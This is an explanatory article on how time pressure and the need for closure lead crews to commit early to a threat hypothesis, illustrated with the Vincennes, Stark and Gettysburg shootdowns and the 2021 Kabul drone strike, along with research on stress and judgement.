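# Need for closure and premature commitment to a threat hypothesis under time pressure

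## Judging an unidentified contact when time is short

A contact is an object that sensors have detected but whose identity or intent someone still has to judge, such as an approaching aircraft, boat or person. When people have to judge quickly, they can commit prematurely to a threat hypothesis, the working belief that the contact is hostile or intends to attack, and then give too little weight to evidence against it. Psychologists explain part of this error by the need for closure, which is the desire for a definite answer, whatever it is, rather than continued uncertainty. Time pressure and stress increase that desire.

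Much of the research concerns ships. In *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998) describe a naval crew facing an aircraft of ambiguous intent as a prime example of decision-making under time pressure, and they see similar demands in medicine, fire-fighting and airline emergencies. They also name two incidents that went wrong in different ways. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the frigate USS Stark failed to stop an Iraqi missile attack in 1987.

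### From detection to engagement

An air-defence decision begins when a radar operator notices a contact. Once the combat system follows its successive positions, operators call it a track and can read off its course, speed and altitude. They then try to establish what it is and whom it belongs to, and after that the intent behind its movements. If time allows, the ship's crew warns it by radio. The last step is deciding whether to fire.

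On a warship, this work takes place in the combat information centre. *Division Officer Training*, an older set of US Navy instruction sheets for junior officers, describes the roles there, although titles vary by ship type. Radar operators detect and report contacts. An identification operator works alongside the people who enter and update tracks. Electronic warfare staff listen for radar emissions and report any from a threatening weapon or aircraft. A weapons coordinator passes firing orders to the gun and missile teams. The tactical action officer evaluates the whole picture for the commanding officer and usually has the authority to release weapons.

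In such a crew, the tactical action officer or the captain is the supervisor, the person who oversees a weapon system and can approve, veto or stop its use of force. Supervisors work mostly from reports and displays. Other people have already sorted the raw observations and discarded what looked irrelevant, so their early interpretations can affect what the supervisor sees.

Suppose a ship's radar picks up an aircraft 75 nautical miles away, flying straight at the ship at 450 knots, or 7.5 nautical miles a minute. If the aircraft carries missiles with a range of 30 nautical miles, it can launch them after six minutes. The crew needs one of those minutes between the order to fire and the interception, which leaves five for everything else. If the aircraft flies low and the radar doesn't detect it until it is 45 nautical miles away, the crew has one minute instead of five.

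Crews can have even less time to respond to a missile already in flight. James Rodney, an officer in the combat information centre of the destroyer USS Gravely during the Houthi attacks in the Red Sea, told reporters that the crew might have only seconds or minutes, according to KTVZ. In TWZ's *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*, a serving surface warfare officer described crews working under high stress from the day they entered the area until the day they left.

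### Identity labels and IFF

Operators record their current judgement of a track as a standard label, which appears on everyone's display as a symbol. The US Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014) takes its definitions of these labels mainly from a NATO agreement.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has yet put the track through identification |
| Unknown | Operators have evaluated the track but have not identified it |
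| Assumed friend | Its characteristics, behaviour or origin suggest a friend |
| Friend | It belongs to a friendly nation, faction or group |
| Neutral | It appears neither to support nor to oppose friendly forces |
| Suspect | It is potentially hostile |
| Hostile | The evidence indicates a threat to friendly forces |

The standard states explicitly that a "hostile" label does not by itself give permission to shoot. A suspect aircraft that obeys air traffic control or follows a recognised traffic pattern is called a "zombie", so a track can behave like an airliner and still carry a suspect label.

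One of the main identification tools is IFF (identification friend or foe). The ship transmits a coded radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft sends back a coded reply, which can include the aircraft's type, unit, mission and altitude. A valid military reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. The air-warfare sheet of *Division Officer Training* notes that an aircraft that doesn't reply may be hostile, neutral, or friendly with a broken transponder. The ship's own IFF can also fail. When the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet in December 2024, the watch team did not know that the ship's IFF was not working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

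Crews therefore look for other evidence. *Who Goes There*, a 1993 study of friendly fire, notes that long-range surveillance can sometimes follow an enemy aeroplane from take-off. Knowing where an aeroplane took off narrows the possibilities a good deal, though less so if airliners use the same airfield.

### Intent and the rules of engagement

Knowing that a military aircraft comes from an unfriendly country does not establish its intent, because it may be on patrol, on a rescue mission, or trying to provoke. Cohen and colleagues drew on interviews with US naval officers about real encounters and found that less experienced officers often judged intent by speed, altitude, range and heading alone. More experienced officers also asked what the other country would gain from an attack, why it would choose this target and this aircraft, and how the aircraft could have located the ship. The last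 question can change how officers interpret a cue. For example, a turn towards the ship no longer looks threatening if the aircraft is too far away to know the ship is there.

One of the officers recalled an aircraft that appeared on radar at close range in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya. It headed for his ship at a speed that suggested a military aircraft, did not answer a radio warning, and then began to circle. The officer suspected an attack, but could explain the circling only by supposing that the aircraft's radar had failed. His captain thought it was an American aircraft with a dead radio, making a poor attempt at the triangular manoeuvre that returning friendly aircraft fly to identify themselves. Both explanations assumed an equipment failure, but the captain found his own less far-fetched. He held fire while the crew kept watching and readied weapons in case he was wrong, and he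 turned out to be right. The story is one participant's recollection, told after he knew the outcome, but it shows how the same few observations can support two opposite hypotheses.

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when a force may fight and within what limits. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for US military lawyers, summarises the American standing rules, which date from 2005. Under them, a unit may use force in self-defence against a hostile act, such as an attack, or against demonstrated hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent force. A threat can be imminent without being immediate. People at any level of command may make this judgement, based on all the facts known to the force at the time. Once the proper authority has declared an enemy force hostile, units may attack its members because they belong to it, without waiting for threatening conduct,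 so identification becomes the main question.

Under the rules, forces should try to calm a situation when time and circumstances permit, and a radio warning is one way to do so. A warning also provides new evidence if the contact answers or turns away. But the rules do not require de-escalation. The text that the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued gives commanders an obligation, as well as a right, to defend their units, and a commander who waits for certainty can breach that obligation. The published rules set no figure for how sure he must be, so he has to judge that himself in the minutes available.

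### When software classifies first

In many combat systems, software assigns the first label to a contact. The crew or a higher command sets identification criteria in advance, and the program compares each track's speed and other data with them and displays a symbol before anyone has studied the contact. The supervisor then has to check a judgement instead of forming one, by examining the data behind the label and comparing it with information the program may lack, such as recent intelligence or the plans of friendly aircraft. The supervisor can then accept the label, correct it, or ask for more evidence.

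The importance of this check depends on the supervisor's authority over the weapon. The supervisor may have to approve each engagement, or may hold only a veto, in which case the system fires unless someone stops it in time. Some shipboard missile systems, including NATO Seasparrow, have had a fully automatic mode for decades. A supervisor who cannot decide may let an attack through if the weapon needs approval to fire. If the supervisor has only a veto, the same indecision lets the software's classification stand, and the ship shoots at something harmless if that classification is wrong.

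### The two errors and the cost of delay

A crew can fire on a harmless contact or fail to stop an attack. Given the same evidence, any policy that makes one of these errors less likely tends to make the other more likely. A captain who demands stronger proof before firing will spare more airliners but also let more attackers come close.

More evidence can reduce both errors, but gathering it takes time, and the contact keeps moving. In the invented case, waiting a minute does little harm when the aircraft is 70 nautical miles away, but at 38 nautical miles it uses up the last chance to intercept the aircraft before it can launch. After that, the ship also has to defend itself against missiles, which are smaller, faster and more numerous than the aircraft. Delay raises the chance of failing to stop an attack, slowly at first and then steeply. It does not affect the chance of firing on an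 aircraft that is not a threat in the same way, because a crew that has not yet fired can still decide not to.

### Weighing the cues

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a standard for how far each observation should move a belief. It is simplest in the form of odds:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the contact is hostile before any cue arrives. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the contact is hostile than if it is not. A ratio above 1 favours the threat hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the cue does not help determine whether the contact is hostile. In the following example, which uses invented figures, the crew starts with odds of 1 to 20 that an approaching aircraft is hostile.

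| Cue | Probability if hostile | Probability if not hostile | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies straight at the ship | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 to 20 |
| Does not answer the radio | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 12 to 20 |
| Climbs steadily | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1/6 | 2 to 20 |

The first two cues raise the probability that the aircraft is hostile from about 5 per cent to 37.5 per cent, and the third lowers it to about 9 per cent. The order of the cues does not affect the final figure, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. But each ratio must allow for the cues already counted. An electrical failure can silence a radio and a transponder together, so silence on both is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent.

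The prior odds of hostile intent matter as much as the cues do. In a training scenario that Cohen and colleagues describe, officers usually held fire when Iranian F-4 fighters approached rapidly. Later in the scenario, after an Iranian boat had fired on them, a similar group of F-4s approached and most officers chose to shoot, although the rules of engagement, read literally, applied exactly as before.

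Cohen and colleagues reject Bayes' rule as a model of expert judgement. They argue that an officer cannot plan against an aircraft that is "70 per cent hostile", and that experienced officers treat conflicting evidence as a sign that one of their assumptions is false, whereas the rule averages it. This is a strong objection to making crews calculate probabilities, but a weaker one to using the rule afterwards to judge whether a cue changed people's assessments too much or too little. Several common biases are also easiest to define as departures from the rule.

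Anchoring is the influence of a starting value or first classification on the final judgement. A crew that first sees the label "suspect" may end up more alarmed than one that first sees "unknown", even when both crews have the same cues and the label adds no information. People give too much weight to early evidence in a primacy effect and to late evidence in a recency effect. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out evidence that fits an existing belief and to interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Navy investigators cited over-reliance on the ship's technology in the Gettysburg case.

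A quick decision can still be a sound one. Commitment is early if a crew settles on a hypothesis soon after detection. It is premature, and by definition a mistake, only if the crew settles while more evidence would still be worth the delay. Working out when that stops being true takes a calculation, but Cohen and colleagues give officers a rough test, under which they should act at once unless all three conditions hold: the risk of waiting is acceptable, a wrong action would have serious consequences, and something about the situation is unusual.

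The outcome alone is not enough to tell which kind of commitment a crew made, since a crew that decides too soon may by luck hit a real attacker, and a crew that waits as long as it should may still be wrong. The time taken to decide is not enough either. Suppose the crew in the invented case commits one minute after detection, before it can tell whether the aircraft is climbing. If detection came at 75 nautical miles, the crew could have waited four more minutes and found out, but if it came at 45, the crew had no time left to wait.

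## What investigations of mistaken engagements found

Judging whether a crew committed prematurely requires knowing what evidence reached the crew and when, and how much time was left. Military investigations are the best source of this information because investigators can compare sensor recordings and radio tapes with what the crew later remembered. They have examined errors that developed within a few minutes aboard warships, and one in Kabul that developed over most of a day.

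### USS Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and Iranian military aircraft. The Airbus was bound for Dubai and 27 minutes late. It climbed towards the ship for seven minutes before Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, and two senior officers added written reviews. Their account, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), relies heavily on the ship's data tapes, which recorded the aircraft's position and altitude throughout.

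| Time (UTC) | Range (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Events aboard Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | An operator labels the new track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 | about 10,000 | The captain decides not to fire yet |
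| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Later in this minute, the captain starts to hear that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 | about 12,400 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

American ships in the Gulf had a standing order to mark every track that originated in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", so the aircraft's first label did not depend on anything it had done. The identification supervisor made the more specific claim that it was an F-14 after he saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, on his separate IFF display. The ship's intelligence linked the reply's code to Iranian F-14s. The airliner never sent that reply. Its transponder used only Mode III, which civil and military aircraft share.

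Fogarty traced the error to the display, which picked up replies from a set distance that the operator had to adjust by hand as the aircraft approached. The supervisor had selected the track over Bandar Abbas and left the setting there for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so he may have read the reply of a military aircraft parked on the airfield. The ship's main system never attached a Mode II reply to the track, and when a colleague queried the aircraft again, he got only Mode III.

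The crew had other reasons for doubt. When the track appeared, the supervisor checked the airline timetable, but the flight had left late and did not match it. At 06:51 an officer who had been watching the track's slow climb jumped up and told Captain Will Rogers and his air-defence adviser that it was possibly a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the report, between two and three minutes before he turned the firing key.

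The strongest contrary evidence was the aircraft's altitude. Crew members stated it correctly in their radio warnings to the aircraft, giving 4,000 feet at 06:49, 7,000 at 06:51 and 10,000 at 06:52. According to Fogarty, the altitudes that reached Rogers over the internal voice circuit were also correct until about 06:53:45. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who reported on tracks over that circuit, announced that the aircraft was descending. The adviser passed this on without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown a climb. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", he testified, meaning colleagues he considered reliable.

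Rogers did not act on the first alarm. He had obtained permission to engage at 20 nautical miles, and his adviser asked him to fire at that range, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. By the time he fired, he could not wait much longer, since his own missiles became less effective inside 10 nautical miles and an Iranian fighter could have launched a missile from 13. His decision is therefore hard to call premature, given the information he had. The criticism fits the adviser and the coordinator better. Both had decided the aircraft was an F-14 soon after 06:50, with more than three minutes left, and checking a console would have taken them a few seconds.

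### Scenario fulfillment

The altitudes given in testimony differed so much from those on the tapes that Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. With their advice, he concluded that after hearing the F-14 report, the coordinator appeared to have distorted data in an unconscious attempt to fit "a preconceived scenario", which Fogarty called "scenario fulfillment".

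The scenario in this case was an attack in which a fighter takes off, ignores warnings and dives at the ship. A person who expects that sequence may perceive or report its next step even when the instruments show something else. This is a stronger claim than one of confirmation bias, because the coordinator's display showed the altitude as a rising number, which left nothing to interpret.

General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation as head of US Central Command, found the explanation reasonable because the coordinator could not have been reading his reports from the display. Fogarty also allowed for two simpler possibilities. The coordinator may have called out only ranges, which were falling, and his listeners may have taken them for altitudes, or he may have confused range with altitude on his screen. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but the second reviewer,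 Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they might not have reached that view independently.

The reviewers also disagreed about whether the false report mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it settled the decision. He argued that even if nobody had mentioned an F-14, the crew would probably have treated the aircraft the same way, as an assumed enemy flying toward the ship. If Crowe was right, scenario fulfillment may explain why one man reported a descent, but not why the captain fired.

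### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

The Aegis combat system connected the ship's radar, computers and weapons. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. The paper uses the case to illustrate algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement.

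The Department of Defense report contradicts them. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. Aegis accurately measured the aircraft's course, speed and climb, and recorded its Mode III reply. The crew applied both labels on the track, "unknown assumed enemy" and "F-14". The ship's automatic identification rule would have labelled a track as an assumed enemy only if it flew at 1,150 knots or more, and the airliner flew at less than 400.

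These measurements were consistent with an airliner but did not prove it was one, because a military aircraft can also climb slowly while replying in Mode III. Still, Fogarty thought Rogers might have held fire if he had relied only on the system's data. The Vincennes crew therefore neglected accurate measurements, but it did not reject a machine classification, because there was none. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, by contrast, software misclassified friendly aircraft as threats.

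### USS Stark

The crew of the frigate USS Stark settled on the belief that an Iraqi jet was harmless. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an American radar aircraft reported that a jet flying down the Gulf was Iraqi. Iraqi pilots often flew that way to attack ships that traded with Iran, and they had not attacked American warships, so Stark's crew expected the jet to pass by. It fired two Exocet missiles at the ship, killing 37 sailors.

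The main contrary evidence was the jet's turn towards the ship at about 21:05 local time, when it was some 32 nautical miles away. The operators in the combat information centre had the track on their displays but did not immediately recognise what the turn meant. They sent their first radio warning at about 21:08, after the pilot had launched a missile. It struck about a minute later, roughly four minutes after the turn. The ship's close-in gun was still on standby, and a lookout saw the missile before any radar operator did. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's investigation, faulted the captain and his senior watch officers for failing to ready the ship's defences.

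A need for closure could produce the error aboard Stark as well as the one aboard Vincennes, since a reassuring answer also ends uncertainty. But Stark's crew felt little pressure until the last minutes, and habit alone may explain why they expected another uneventful flight.

The attack on Stark also affected the later case. Afterward, commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at. Fogarty listed the thought of Stark among the influences on Rogers. An officer who remembers the harm done by waiting too long will accept weaker evidence of an attack. This can be reasonable given the stakes, but it makes a mistaken shootdown more likely.

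### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken them for anti-ship cruise missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen were firing at the carrier's group. The two men in the first jet ejected before a missile destroyed it. After the explosion, Gettysburg launched another missile at the second jet, which was about a minute behind the first. That missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. TWZ, which quotes the Navy's investigation at length, attributes the misidentification to the ship without singling out an operator or program.

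Several sources of contrary information failed together. The ship's IFF was not working that night, and the watch team did not know. It had already broken down repeatedly during the voyage. Link 16, the radio network on which American units share their positions, had dropped out many times in the preceding days and hours. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar aircraft overhead also had faults. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and its officers had not helped plan the air strikes from which aircraft were returning.

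Faulty equipment explains a good deal about mistaken engagements. When a ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system is broken, every aircraft seems silent, so silence is equally likely from a friend or an enemy (a likelihood ratio of 1). A crew that doesn't know about the fault will count silence as evidence of a threat, and can reach the wrong conclusion through sound reasoning.

The faults do not account for everything. People called on the ship to cease fire, and the crew either ignored the calls or did not hear them. The crew was discounting contrary evidence only if it heard the calls and kept firing; otherwise, the problem was communications. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that the Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but that commanders saw the danger too late for it to help. In U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman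 Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup", which means crew members speaking up firmly when they see a colleague making a mistake.

### The Kabul drone strike

The crews of Vincennes, Stark and Gettysburg had to decide within minutes. The American team that carried out a drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had about eight hours, and still killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the city's airport. Commanders expected another attack and had intelligence that it would involve a white Toyota Corolla.

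The team based its first interpretation on that intelligence. It began following a white Corolla after the car stopped at a place the team associated with Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He spent the day giving colleagues lifts and collecting containers of water, which the people watching mistook for explosives.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and in November 2021 attributed it to execution errors, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The last and most important piece of contrary evidence was video of a child near the car about two minutes before the launch. The team did not notice the child, though Said judged that this was easy to miss at the time.

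Extra time reduces error only if it yields observations that are more likely under one hypothesis than the other. White Corollas are among the most common cars in Kabul, and a man may load containers and drive between offices for many reasons. Each observation was nearly as likely under one hypothesis as the other, but the team treated them as growing support for a threat. Watching for longer may have made the team more confident without giving it better evidence. The case also shows that people can commit prematurely without a deadline minutes away, although fear of another bombing put the team under pressure all day.

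The loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026, during the war with Iran, may eventually belong with these cases. US Central Command attributed the losses to "an apparent friendly fire incident". According to NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives*, the command added that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident and that all six crew members had ejected safely. The command did not say in that statement who misidentified the jets or what they mistook them for.

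### Other explanations for the Vincennes error

The Vincennes record is detailed enough to test psychological explanations against others, such as the design of the displays. The four large screens that Rogers and his senior officers used could not show altitude in real time. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read a number on a smaller console, remember it, and compare it with a later one. Crowe found that Aegis had performed as designed, but recommended that the large screens show whether a contact was ascending or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that when the findings came out, the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, said the Navy would modify the devices that displayed critical information on approaching targets, which amounts to an admission that the design contributed.

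The organisation of the crew also played a part. Rogers had given the leading role in air defence to his adviser, who had to speak to headquarters by radio at the same time. This left the ship's regular air-defence coordinator, an inexperienced officer, working largely as a console operator. Fogarty thought the petty officer who reported the descent had taken a leading role because he considered the coordinator weak. The internal voice circuit was crowded, and the crew had to switch channels when it degraded. The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988* includes a 1992 thesis that explains the shootdown through organisational factors like these, whereas other accounts usually emphasise stress.

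Poor training and fatigue have less support as explanations. The ship had sailed early and missed two exercises designed for the region, but it had completed several others, and Fogarty judged the crew adequately trained. Crist cited an explanation that attributed the false altitude reports to fatigue combined with stress and combat. However, the crew had gone to battle stations only 34 minutes before the airliner took off, and the investigators reported no measurements of fatigue.

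The crew may also have reasoned sensibly from a high prior expectation of attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of trouble over the American holiday weekend, and Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airfield during a naval battle in April. But the timetable listed ten civilian flights from Bandar Abbas that day, while F-14s had flown about one patrol a day in the preceding week. The gunfight made an attack more likely than one would estimate based on those figures alone, but nobody can say by how much.

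Even with a high prior, the crew seems to have overrated some cues. Rogers counted the unanswered warnings as a sign of hostility, but they were weak evidence of it because an innocent airliner was quite likely to stay silent. The command itself had briefed ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military distress frequency. The warnings on the civil frequency did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing, and the pilot was probably too busy with air traffic control to listen.

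The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, looked at the same track at about 06:53 and judged it no threat. He relied on its distance from his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions, and past experience. Two of his operators thought it was a regular passenger flight. Rogers also knew that there were no radar emissions, but he reasoned that an F-14 could attack with its radar off. The Sides captain's judgment suggests that the evidence could be interpreted as something other than an attack. Bias aboard Vincennes may not explain the difference, though, because the aircraft was not flying toward Sides, and Sides had not been exchanging fire with gunboats.

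### The limits of investigation records

The investigation was careful, but analysts could not recover from the tapes what Rogers, his adviser and the tactical action officer had called up on their own displays. Their attention mattered most, but the record of what they were looking at depends on what they said afterwards.

Several crew members recalled seeing the aircraft at about 7,800 feet around the time of the launch, but the tapes showed it near 13,000. Fogarty found that one supervisor's figure matched the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as the wreck fell into the sea. The crew had remembered a real observation from after the strike as if it came before. The tapes could not show whether they had also misremembered when they held particular doubts and beliefs.

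The ship's own report of the engagement repeated the 7,800-foot figure, and Crowe soon gave the public a similar version. He initially said that the aircraft had been diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and had left the normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty corrected both points. The institutions involved had interests to protect, which is a reason for caution about how they assigned blame. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for the reputation of Aegis before leaked findings put the fault on its operators. John Buche, a US diplomat who worked on the aftermath, recalled in an oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that the government was in "full damage-control mode".

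Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the decisive clue look more obvious than it was. The standard they choose can increase or reduce this hindsight effect. Fogarty judged Rogers by the information he actually used, and called his conduct prudent. The Gettysburg investigators judged their captain's decision by all the information available to him, and found that it was not prudent, as Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) also reported. If Fogarty had applied the second standard, the climbing altitude on the consoles would have counted heavily against Rogers.

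Disasters are also a biased sample of decisions. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. An investigation of a single engagement cannot show how often crews in the other encounters settled on an identification just as early and were right, or changed their minds in time. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much early commitment raises the risk of error.

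Motive is the hardest thing for an investigation to establish. The coordinator aboard Vincennes behaved as someone with a strong need for closure might, but his conduct also fits fear of a missile, a misread number, or his own explanation, that officers absorbed in the gunfight might forget the aircraft. Someone who mainly wanted a definite answer would be expected to accept a firm early report of an airliner as readily as the coordinator accepted the F-14 identification, while someone who mainly feared an attack would be expected to keep doubting it. An investigation cannot test this, because it cannot rerun the same seven minutes with a different first report, as an experiment could.

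## Need for closure and how pressure raises it

In *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996), the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster set out the theory of need for closure, which treats wanting a definite answer and fearing a particular answer as separate motives. Some people have a stronger need for closure than others throughout their lives, but each person's need also rises and falls with the situation. Earlier accounts had explained closed minds by personality type. The situational part of the theory matters most for a ship's crew, because it predicts that pressure can make almost anyone settle on an answer early.

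### The costs and benefits of an answer

In *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness*, Kruglanski (2004) starts from the fact that people can always look for more information but have to stop somewhere in order to act. In his theory, the need for closure grows with the perceived benefits of having an answer and drawbacks of lacking one. It shrinks when people see benefits in staying undecided or dangers in committing themselves.

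A deadline raises the need for closure because having an answer lets a person act in time. An answer also ends the work of processing information, so anything that makes this work harder or less pleasant should raise the need too. Kruglanski lists noise, fatigue, boredom and alcohol. The need also rises when people whose opinion matters admire decisiveness, or when someone has to give a judgement. An identification operator near the end of a night watch, listening to a crowded voice circuit while the captain waits for an answer, is under several of these influences at once. Fear of a serious mistake and enjoyment of the problem both lower the need.

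These influences place a person on a scale from a strong desire for closure to a strong desire to avoid it. Kruglanski and Webster assume that the effects are monotonic, meaning that each increase in the need makes people close their minds a little more. Kruglanski also treats the causes as equivalent, and acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. If it is correct, noise should produce the same kind of hasty judgement as a deadline, even though noise doesn't reduce the time available.

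Kruglanski also assumes that people do not notice the need for closure influencing them. Someone who stops searching early feels that he has considered about the right amount of evidence. An officer may therefore testify sincerely that he weighed the evidence, even if he reached his conclusion too soon.

Wanting to be accurate does not always protect against premature commitment. When a source seems beyond doubt, a person who wants to be right may accept its answer more readily. The air-defence adviser aboard Vincennes relied on colleagues he trusted, and may have thought he was being careful.

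### Urgency, permanence and the point where a belief forms

In the theory, the need for closure produces two tendencies. Urgency is the tendency to reach an answer as soon as possible, and it leads people to seize on the first information that yields one. Permanence is the tendency to keep an answer for as long as possible, and it leads people to freeze, holding on to the answer and giving later contrary information too little weight. Kruglanski derives both from a dislike of having no answer, since seizing ends that state and freezing keeps it from returning.

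The two tendencies have opposite effects on a person's openness to information. Someone with a strong need for closure looks eagerly for cues and is easy to persuade before forming a belief, but resists persuasion afterwards. Kruglanski and Webster call the dividing point crystallisation, when the person begins to treat a tentative guess as fact. An officer who welcomes every report about a new track in the first minute may therefore ignore reports in the third, although neither his character nor the pressure on him has changed.

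Researchers can test this claim only if they can tell whether a belief has formed without looking at how the person treats later evidence. Otherwise, they could label any openness "seizing" and any resistance "freezing" after the event. Kruglanski, Webster and Klem gave only some participants enough material to form a firm opinion, and found that noise made those participants harder to persuade and the others easier to persuade. Researchers have no such control in a combat information centre. Records show when an operator entered a label, but he may have decided well before then or may still have doubts afterwards.

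### Any answer or a particular one

Psychologists call a motive directional if it favours a particular conclusion. The handbook chapter *Motivated thinking* classes both the wish to be accurate and the wish for a clear decision as nondirectional. Kruglanski calls a directional motive a need for specific closure. A captain who wants to identify a track, whatever it turns out to be, has a need for nonspecific closure. If he hopes it is an airliner, he also has a need for specific closure. People can want to avoid closure too. An officer may prefer to leave a track as "unknown" because any label could turn out to be a serious mistake, or may not want to learn that a track he labelled friendly is hostile.

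People with a directional motive tend to stop searching when the early evidence supports the answer they want and to keep looking when it does not. A need for nonspecific closure makes people stop whichever answer the early evidence supports.

A crew afraid of attack may have both motives, but fear can have opposite effects. Nobody aboard wants to be under attack, so a frightened crew could be too ready to accept signs that a contact is harmless. Fear can also make people quicker to see danger. Taylor and Davis, writing about soldiers and first responders, argue that when information is ambiguous, it is probably adaptive to treat a possible danger as real until the context shows otherwise. A crew could follow that policy because of the harm a missed attack would do, without disliking uncertainty. When fear has this second effect, it and the need for closure both favour keeping a first report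 of a fighter, and they conflict only when the first report is of an airliner.

### Stress without a deadline

Keinan's 1987 experiment tested whether a threat makes people decide before they have looked at all the options. The participants were 101 undergraduates (59 women and 42 men) aged 20 to 40. They solved multiple-choice analogy problems, which give a pair of words such as "nose" and "scent" and ask for another pair related in the same way. They worked on an interactive computer, which let Keinan follow how they went through the options. One group faced a threat of electric shock that it could control, another faced one that it could not control, and a third faced no threat. Nobody had a time limit.

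Both threatened groups tended significantly more than the third group to answer before considering every option. They also went through the options less systematically. Whether participants could control the threat made no difference. How participants searched the options correlated with whether their answers were correct.

The participants had no time limit, so a shortage of time cannot explain their haste. Their commitment was premature because they could easily have looked at the remaining options.

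It is less clear that a need for closure caused this. Someone who wants an answer quickly can still look through the options in order and stop at the first good one. The disorderly search suggests that the threat also disrupted the participants' control of their attention. They may also have hurried because they wanted to finish the session and get away from the shocks, not because they minded leaving a question open.

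Tohill and Holyoak (2000) object that a threat of shock during the task changes the nature of the task. One way to avoid this is to cause the stress beforehand. *The impact of semantic distance and induced stress on analogical reasoning* (2012) took this approach and found that stress still impaired judgement. After a first set of problems without stress, some participants counted backwards from 1,000 in steps of 13 while the experimenters urged them to go faster. The others counted up from 0 in ones. The participants who had counted backwards reported more anxiety and then judged analogies less accurately, mainly because they accepted more false ones.

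Ordinary stress may have a similar effect. Klein and Baradell (1993), in *Relationship of life stress and body consciousness to hypervigilant decision making*, gave Keinan's analogies to 61 students and measured the stressful events in their lives and their current anxiety. More anxious students did worse, but this is only a correlation, and difficulty with the analogies may have caused the anxiety.

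Research on arousal, the body's state of alertness, also links stress to a shorter search for information. The research note *Decision making under stress* (2015) describes work by Szymon Wichary, Jörg Rieskamp and a colleague. Their results suggest that people under emotional stress look at less information before deciding. The note leaves open whether this is harmful. A short search can work well if the person looks at the most informative cue first, but a warship's crew cannot always choose which cue arrives first.

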